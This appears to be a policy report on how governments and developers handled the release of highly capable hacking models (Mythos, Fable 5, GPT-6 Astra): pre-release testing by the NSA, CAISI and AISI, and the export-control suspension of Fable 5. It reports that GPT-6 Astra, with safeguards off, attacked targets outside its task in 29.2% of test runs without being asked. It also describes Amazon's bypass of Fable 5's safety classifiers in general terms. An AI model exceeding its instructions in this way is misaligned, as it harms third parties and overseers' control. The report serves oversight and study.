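Sceptics have argued that earlier models could already do much of this. AISLE, a security company, gave small, freely downloadable models the pieces of code containing several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and the models could detect the flaws. But AISLE's researchers already knew where to look. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part was finding a flaw within millions of lines of code and then proving it was real. Other experts replied that someone could split a large program into pieces and give each one to a small model. That might well work, but the models would also have to avoid raising thousands of false alarms over harmless code, and AISLE's result gives little indication of whether they could.

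The sceptics had better evidence from curl, a library that many programs use to transfer data. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had. There may have been little left to find, since curl is among the most heavily examined programs in the world, but if so, earlier tools had already found the other flaws.

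Epoch AI separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had judged the two models equal because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

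The evidence that the model is better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in the standard public catalogue was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free use, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage here probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That is open to some doubt, though. According to thezvi, XBOW, a security company that tested the model, called it extremely powerful for auditing source code but wrote that it tends to overstate how much its findings matter in practice.

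More than 100 cybersecurity experts wrote to the Trump administration in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. They were asking officials to lift restrictions on the company's newest models, so playing down the difference helped their case. There is still good evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which Anthropic cited when it limited the release. If older models were already nearly as good at finding flaws, organisations outside Glasswing lost less by being left out, because they could search their own code with models anyone could buy.

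### What governments did with the warning

Most of this evidence appeared after officials had to act. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the first to publish an independent check. Besides the simulated attack on a corporate network, it gave the model expert-level exercises that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden file. No model had completed any of these before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also published advice for defenders, so British organisations outside Glasswing had official guidance.

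Some US agencies could use the model while others had only been briefed on it. A company official said Anthropic had briefed CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA still had no access, although the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA, which infrastructure operators look to for warnings, therefore had to advise them about a tool it couldn't try. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, but Axios could not establish whether the turmoil there had slowed its efforts to get access. By July, CISA was using Mythos to audit government code, according to the headline of Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

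Banks heard about the model early. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and on 10 April a Fortune headline reported an emergency meeting with every major Wall Street chief executive. The White House held calls with the heads of technology and security companies. Operators of water, power and health services had fewer ways to get information, since few of them were among Glasswing's first members. Three weeks after the launch, California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC) published a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), that gave the release date as 14 April, a week too late. The mistake was harmless, but it suggests that the state's analysts had not been briefed directly.

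This happened during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February the company refused to remove safeguards that prevented the use of its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring it a supply-chain risk, a label previously used only for foreign companies suspected of helping spies. A judge blocked the designation in March. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos by April. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported on 17 April that Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, planned to question Dario Amodei about the model.

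The dispute made it riskier for Anthropic to warn the government early, because officials who had just tried to blacklist the company could have used the information against it. Anthropic still warned them, perhaps because it thought the model's danger outweighed the risk to the company, or because it hoped that a model the government badly wanted would repair the relationship. Insurance Journal reports that the conflict eased after the limited release. A developer with a less useful discovery couldn't count on the same result.

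American intelligence agencies later tested the model on some of the government's most sensitive systems. An unnamed official told the Associated Press in June that it had identified vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June, when he said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The official's account is safer to rely on, partly because Warner mentioned the tests only briefly. Even then, the seriousness of the vulnerabilities depends on how much access the testers gave the model at the start, since a flaw that only a trusted insider can reach is much less dangerous than one anybody can reach.

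By May the administration was divided over which agency should lead AI evaluation, and a developer with urgent news could not be sure which would be in charge a month later. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* describes a sharp split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role in evaluating models and the Commerce Department a smaller one. An earlier draft framework would have had the Pentagon lead testing of AI systems for federal, state and local government use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). CAISI, Commerce's testing unit, announced new agreements with developers, then had to take the page down within days. Its staff got no explanation, a source told Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). CAISI was in a weak position to resist because,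 as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, no statute sets out its duties.

### Who gained time, and who had to wait

Glasswing gave its partners a head start. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 was released without those safeguards to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with Glasswing's members. Within days, a government directive led the company to disable both. A week before the release, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If that forecast is right, the 90-day timetable leaves enough time to patch most flaws found in the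 spring, provided that maintainers keep up and users install the patches.

The head start also depended on keeping the model from everyone else. CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that members of a private online group searching for unreleased models had gained access. The account came from one unnamed member of the group. If it is accurate, some hobbyists were using the model before the national cyber defence agency was.

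Critics objected more to Anthropic choosing the first members than to which members it chose. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan he was struck by how much everyone relied on the judgement of "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Some open-source developers wanted the model released so that every defender could use it. That would have given it to attackers too, and maintainers would probably have struggled to keep up, judging by the patching figures. The model could still have leaked if a government had made the choice. In 2016 the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that most experts believe the NSA had built, and criminals used some of the code in the WannaCry attack.

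In practice the American government soon had a say as well. By May the White House was refusing wider access, according to the blogger thezvi, who quotes Logan Graham of Anthropic as saying that a shortage of computing power had never limited the rollout. Germany was asking for the model. Thezvi believes, though he calls his understanding "non-confident", that Anthropic wanted to grant such requests and the American government vetoed them. If he is right, foreign governments' access depended on decisions by both Anthropic and the American government, and they had no part in either.

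On 2 June, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet its security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large organisations. A small maintainer could apply through a separate open-source programme or wait for Anthropic's reports.

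Money may matter as much as access to the model. AISI found that the model got further into the simulated networks when it could use more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) repeats Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A bank can probably afford that, but a volunteer who maintains a software library the bank depends on can't.

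Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually take over this work. Six months later, Anthropic was still running the programme. On 6 October it expanded a scheme with three levels of access and moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels. Security teams can now apply to the scheme instead of waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

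## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

American officials learned about Mythos Preview because Anthropic decided to tell them. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after the announcement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a regular procedure for such warnings. Britain had been developing its own procedure through AISI. Neither country can force a developer to take part. In September the White House reportedly asked two American developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them.

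### What the executive order sets up

The order applies to "covered frontier models". A model is covered once its hacking ability passes a threshold on a classified benchmark. The White House text sets no criteria based on name, cost or computing power. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Pentagon. CAISI, the civilian office with the most practice at testing unreleased models, is part of the Commerce Department. The department has a consultative role in designing the scheme, but the director doesn't have to consult it about whether a particular model is covered.

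The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train their models towards a public test, and foreign intelligence services could learn from it which attacks the NSA fears. But secrecy also makes it hard for a developer to tell how close its next model is to the threshold. The order partly deals with this by letting companies ask for a determination while still developing a model.

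A participating developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The 30 days count back from the partners' access, which may come well before public release. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* puts the partners' access within the 30 days, but under the order the government gets access before they do.

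This makes a large difference to a staged release such as Project Glasswing. Suppose Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview three weeks before the 7 April announcement. A 30-day government window before the partners' access would have opened on 15 February, nine days before Anthropic's own staff began using an early version. Either the government would have had less than 30 days, or the partners would have started their repairs later.

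A May draft of the order allowed a window of up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. Trump called off a signing ceremony that month, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

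The order gives most of its work to agencies that have to defend computer systems, and only some of it concerns testing:

| Body | Job under the order | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the benchmark and framework; decides which models are covered | 60 days for the design |
| Treasury | Helps design the benchmark and framework; forms a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair | 60 days; 30 days for the clearinghouse |
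| CISA | Helps design the benchmark and framework; issues directives to civilian agencies; helps hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools | 60 days; 30 days for the directives |
| Commerce Department | Advises on the benchmark and framework | 60 days |
| Pentagon | Gives priority to defending its own information systems | 30 days |
| Office of Management and Budget | Looks for grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | 30 days |
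| Office of Personnel Management | Expands the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 60 days |
| Attorney General | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

The order sets out no further step for a model with an alarming score. It doesn't let the NSA delay a release or require the developer to add safeguards. Officials can use the 30 days to repair government systems, and they can try to persuade the developer to wait or to choose its first users carefully.

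The US government may have more leverage over developers than the order's voluntary terms suggest. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications" because it sets up a permanent system for reviewing models before release. The order also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after it was signed, the government used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic's newest models. A developer that saw this, or that wants federal contracts, may well treat an invitation from the NSA almost as an instruction. That could increase participation, but it could also make companies more careful about what they volunteer.

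### What has followed since June

The framework was due on 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the testing metrics were also undisclosed. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT*, a White House official outlined the purpose of the tests, which would check whether a model can identify vulnerabilities and penetrate outside networks.

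The reasons for keeping a benchmark secret don't apply to every part of the procedure. A utility or an allied government could plan better if it knew which agency would warn it and roughly when, and an attacker would learn little from that.

In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov's article *Tim Kosiba* notes that he didn't say whether the voluntary arrangement was fully running or whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased model. Access could mean using a service that the company hosts, or running the model on the government's own machines. Running it on government machines lets the NSA test the model against secret systems without the company watching, but it also creates another copy to guard.

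Earlier that month the White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. This is a serious gap. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Both models come from Chinese companies, which would probably not have volunteered them to the NSA. An American open-weight developer might have done so, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. The programme gives the government time to prepare for the first model with a new ability, but no notice of the freely available one that may follow within months.

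### CAISI's separate agreements

CAISI tests models under its own agreements with the companies, made before the order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, when the office was still called the US AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities, so all five companies it counts as major American developers were taking part.

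The agreements are broader than the executive order in some ways. Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that they allow testing after release as well as before, work in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies. CAISI also looks at biological and chemical risks. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Reuters reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who asks a public model for help with an attack may learn only that it refuses. With the safeguards off, the tester can find out what someone could do with the model after stealing it or bypassing its safeguards.

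*Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying that CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies it tests. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to lead the office, then lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. Someone who has worked for a developer can understand its results and knows whom to contact there, but that history also gives officials a reason to doubt the person's loyalty.

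A developer can therefore take a dangerous new model to CAISI under its agreement, to the NSA under the order, or to both. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether a test by one counts for the other.

### How AISI works with developers

AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, so it can brief ministers from inside the government. It relies on voluntary agreements with companies. Google DeepMind has signed a research memorandum with AISI, and Microsoft's agreement with AISI is similar to its agreement with CAISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that tests before release have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Companies benefit from hearing about a weakness while they can still fix it, which probably explains much of AISI's access.

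The institute's most difficult published test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. OpenAI's models ran with their safeguards disabled. On 1 December AISI published the results with a technical report, and the NCSC published advice alongside it.

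GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The Astra models succeeded partly by forming hypotheses and testing them with experiments, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

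AISI calls its findings a floor for what the models can do, which is reasonable in that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the scores. But the test was too easy to be a good guide to attacks on real companies, because nobody was defending the network, one important protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, therefore told organisations to revisit their risk assessments but warned them not to conclude that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

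AISI acts here as a broker between OpenAI and British organisations that have no contact with its model testers. In Gould and Fernandez's terms, AISI is the gatekeeper, and the NCSC is a representative when it passes the government's conclusion to everyone else. They also translate test scores, which mean little to a hospital manager, into advice the manager can act on, such as to reconsider a risk assessment.

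AISI is a more useful intermediary because it publishes its findings. Other researchers can read the caveats and disagree with the conclusions, which they can't do with an NSA assessment. Publishing also partly protects AISI from the suspicion that it softens results to keep its access to models, though outsiders still can't see what it leaves out. But if a developer stops supplying models, AISI has nothing new to pass on.

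### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra soon after the American framework was ready. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top level for hacking in its safety policy. It was OpenAI's first model to come that close. The 2025 version of the policy requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, because an employee, an intruder or the model itself could cause harm before release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

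OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September. Two days later it began to release Astra to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to follow with subscribers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers was to have the full abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI staged the release by function, offering most of Astra widely but restricting its advanced hacking abilities, whereas Anthropic had kept the whole of Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI's approach gives ordinary customers more, but it depends much more on the safeguards.

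AISI is the only public body to confirm that it tested Astra before release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the testing in a letter to the parliamentary committee chair Liam Byrne, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The evidence about American testing is indirect. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI covers unreleased models. A senior American official told Politico that reviewing American models before foreign partners get them "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, at least one agency had Astra before AISI did. But the official was defending a disputed request and didn't name an agency or a date. Only days before the release, the NSA's deputy director had declined to confirm any such access.

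The dates leave little time for the full procedure in the executive order. Thirty days before 3 September was 4 August, the day after the White House announced the framework was finished. If OpenAI had first approached the NSA when it published its warning, the agency would have had 27 days. The agency could have had longer if OpenAI gave it the model before warning the public, or if CAISI had already been testing the model.

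AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. It had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed a software supply-chain attack on targets outside its assigned task without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

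The finding concerns what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, so a threshold based only on hacking ability would miss it. Two models could score the same on the NSA's benchmark even if one strayed outside its instructions more than four times as often. The runs were simulated and the safeguards were off, so the percentages don't predict how often a customer's copy would behave this way, but they are a strong reason to watch the model closely when it works on its own.

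OpenAI may have had these results before it released the model, since AISI tested the early version. Customers and other governments did not get them until almost four weeks after the release. Such a delay can be defensible if it gives a company time to fix a weakness, but here many of the people who needed to decide how far to trust the model were already using it.

### Who tests first

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, without AISI testing it first. ITPro reports that Anthropic had never left the institute out before, and that similar American bodies did get access. The Financial Times cited British officials who saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

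A possible explanation is that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

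The American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the developers were American companies. These reasons have some merit. Wider sharing raises the risk of a leak, and the U.S. government, which could most easily be blamed for an American model, has a reason to examine it first. The claim that this had always been the policy is harder to accept without dates. Mint describes the request as a change for AISI, which had routinely tested models before their public release.

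The British government played the matter down. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but the government's public statement said only that AISI continued to work closely with Washington and the companies. De Zoete had already told Byrne that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, which was a fair defence against the suggestion that Anthropic had snubbed AISI in particular. But AISI's value to Britain depends on seeing models that other organisations can't, and its special relationship with Anthropic had not given it access to this one.

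Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and OpenAI declined to comment on the request. Mint writes that Anthropic appears to have followed the request, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says outright that it led Anthropic to exclude the British testers. That is plausible, particularly since the government had restricted foreign access to the company's models in June. But Anthropic hadn't given that reason publicly, and the press learned of the request more than three weeks after the launch. ITPro also suggests that Anthropic refused AISI a second model in September, but this rests on the Politico report, which neither company had confirmed.

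The request put an American agency between AISI and the developers, whom AISI had previously dealt with directly. That same week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York to present Britain as an "honest broker" on AI at the United Nations. Britain could hardly claim that its technical knowledge qualified it to broker between the United States and other countries if the United States decided when Britain could acquire that knowledge.

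The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction, so American developers could again give AISI early access. LBC, also citing the Telegraph, credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Representatives for Trump and the two companies didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal.

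In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described AISI's model as having been under threat, and urged AISI to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. The December results show that AISI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but not whether it did so before release or whether Anthropic had since provided Mythos 5.1. AISI said it planned to use Zero Energy on other companies' models, which suggests it expected to have access to them.

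### How much can a short test establish?

A 30-day window is reasonably generous for tests that already exist, though critics of testing before release often say the windows are too short. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so 16 runs of that length would fit in 30 days one after another, and testers with enough computing power can run many at once. The median successful run cost $429, so money isn't much of an obstacle either.

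But AISI took five months to build the network. If a new model solves all of the government's tests, officials would not have time to build a comparable network in the order's 30 days or the draft's 90. They would know that the model had exceeded their tests, but not by how much. The companies and the White House bargained over the length of the window, but what officials learn during it probably depends more on the supply of unsolved tests.

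More time would help with repairs. In Project Glasswing, serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, so an agency that spends the first half of its 30 days working out what a model can do has little time left to fix the flaws the model finds.

Test results also go out of date when the model changes, as AISI found with Mythos Preview. A product line can change quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 64% less time and 60% less money than the previous Astra model. The executive order doesn't specify how much a covered model must change before it should go back to the NSA. CAISI's agreements handle this better because they allow tests after release, but CAISI is a small office and would have to choose which updates to examine.

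Safeguards can change even more easily. Officials can test a model with its safeguards off to learn how much harm it could do if they failed, but this doesn't show whether they will fail. Their reliability may change whenever the developer adjusts them or an outsider finds a new way around them. This matters especially for a release like Astra's, where the public version differs from the restricted one in its safeguards.

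### What compulsion could and could not fix

All the large American developers have voluntarily signed testing agreements with CAISI, and AISI has routinely tested unreleased models despite having no legal power to demand them. Companies that take part get free expert scrutiny and some credibility. But these incentives can disappear when a test would be most useful, for instance because a competitor is about to launch or because the company expects the result to delay its own release.

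A legal duty would help with that problem in the United States, where the developers are. But a company forced to submit a model might not explain its odd results or suggest what else to look at, as a volunteer might. The duty would also require an agency able to use the access. If every developer had to submit every major version to CAISI at its present size, the result would mostly be a backlog.

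Britain has less power to require testing. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, but that wouldn't have affected Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering there. If the United States asked a developer to refuse a British demand, the developer would probably side with the government that had more power over it. Narayan argues that Britain should develop more of the technology itself, which would strengthen its position but take years.

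The American government has its own reasons to use this power sparingly. Britain's AISI is much better funded than CAISI, its American counterpart, and AISI's published work has been the main independent evidence about several of these models. Because both countries use much of the same software, a British test that exposes a weakness in a widely used operating system also protects American hospitals. British tests also give American officials a second opinion if an American agency is understaffed or under political pressure to approve a model.

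Testing in sequence also leaves AISI less time than testing in parallel. Suppose a developer will wait 30 days before giving a model to its first partners. If American agencies go first and take 20 days, AISI gets only 10. If both start on the first day, each gets the full 30, but someone has to protect a second copy of the model or a second secure connection. The American concern about leaks could justify a head start of a few days, perhaps longer for a model as capable as Astra. With an open-ended request to wait, AISI wouldn't know when it could start, and the developer has little reason to delay a release until AISI has had its turn.

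## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5

The June review order gave American officials no power to stop a release, so they turned to export-control law when a release alarmed them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without government approval. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

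Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, which only some of Project Glasswing's partners could use. The dates below come from Herrera and Nolan and from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells American officials about a safeguard bypass in Fable 5 |
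| 12 June | Anthropic receives the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time and has both models offline by 10 pm |
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks end with the controls still in place |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 starts to return worldwide |

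The public had used Fable 5 for three days and then went without it for almost three weeks.

### How Amazon's report reached the government

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and is its main cloud supplier. Soon after the launch, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 and found a way around some of its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought up the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

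In this account, Anthropic heard first and the government heard more or less by accident. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering the administration's request for feedback. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked Amazon what it thought of Fable 5 and Jassy used the call to reply. If officials did ask, they were already looking for problems two days after the launch. *Investor and Informant*, a newsletter article by aicentral, claims that at least five other companies also contacted officials that Thursday and Friday, but it gives no source.

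Amazon's motives are hard to infer from its interests. As an investor in Anthropic, it stood to lose if the company had to withdraw its best product, but it also sells access to competing models. Herrera and Nolan could not determine whether Jassy expected the government to respond with export controls.

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". On Friday morning, Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met to discuss the model. They then tried to reach Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Two officials said he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for him around noon, that he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic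 had offered other leaders in the meantime.

Amodei took part in three calls, with about half a dozen officials in all. The officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company got a 90-minute deadline and had no warning before that day that the government saw a national security threat. These accounts are broadly compatible, since the directive came only about four hours after the calls began.

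Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the directive, that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a report that it "believed" was the basis of the order. So Anthropic probably already had Amazon's finding, but had to guess that the government was acting on it.

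In Gould and Fernandez's terms, Amazon was a liaison between Anthropic and the government, but the two were already in close contact. Anthropic says it had worked closely with the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national cyber director's office since April, and that American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A chief executive bypassed those contacts and took the finding to a cabinet secretary. Cai and Haslett name no model testers among the officials on Friday's calls. Direct contacts between a developer and a government help less in an emergency if the people who have them aren't part of the discussions.

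Trust was also low before Jassy called. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off the company's access when asked. Some news accounts named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

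### The case for the order and the case against it

Officials had reasonable grounds for concern, because Anthropic considered the underlying model too dangerous for the public without safeguards, and Amazon had found a way past some of them within two days. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites an official who told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none exceeded the level of Mythos. The White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly after he refused. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

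Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. The company's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls these extra requests a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass may therefore produce an answer that the classifiers would normally block but that isn't dangerous. A universal bypass, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be much worse, and Anthropic said that no tester had found one in Fable 5.

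Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small Anthropic model) and Kimi K2.7 (from the Chinese company Moonshot).

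If these tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and the company's account changed a little. Its 12 June statement mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the exploit demonstration appeared in its 30 June account. After the models returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop, which includes exploit development. Officials therefore had some reason to think that Amazon had got beyond the safety margin, even if a much weaker model could have written the same code.

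The two sides were also partly answering different questions. Anthropic measured what this bypass had produced, while officials seem to have worried about what the next one might produce, given what the model could do without its safeguards. Tests on weaker models don't settle that. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were asking for safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say no developer knows how to build them. Anthropic had said the same when it launched Fable 5. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model. On the public evidence, officials had good reason to ask urgent questions but a much weaker case for a worldwide shutdown.

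Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This objection would apply even if officials were right about the bypass. Secrecy about the suspicion involving China could be needed to protect an intelligence source, but the government had little reason to keep the bypass secret from Anthropic, since Amazon had already told the company about it.

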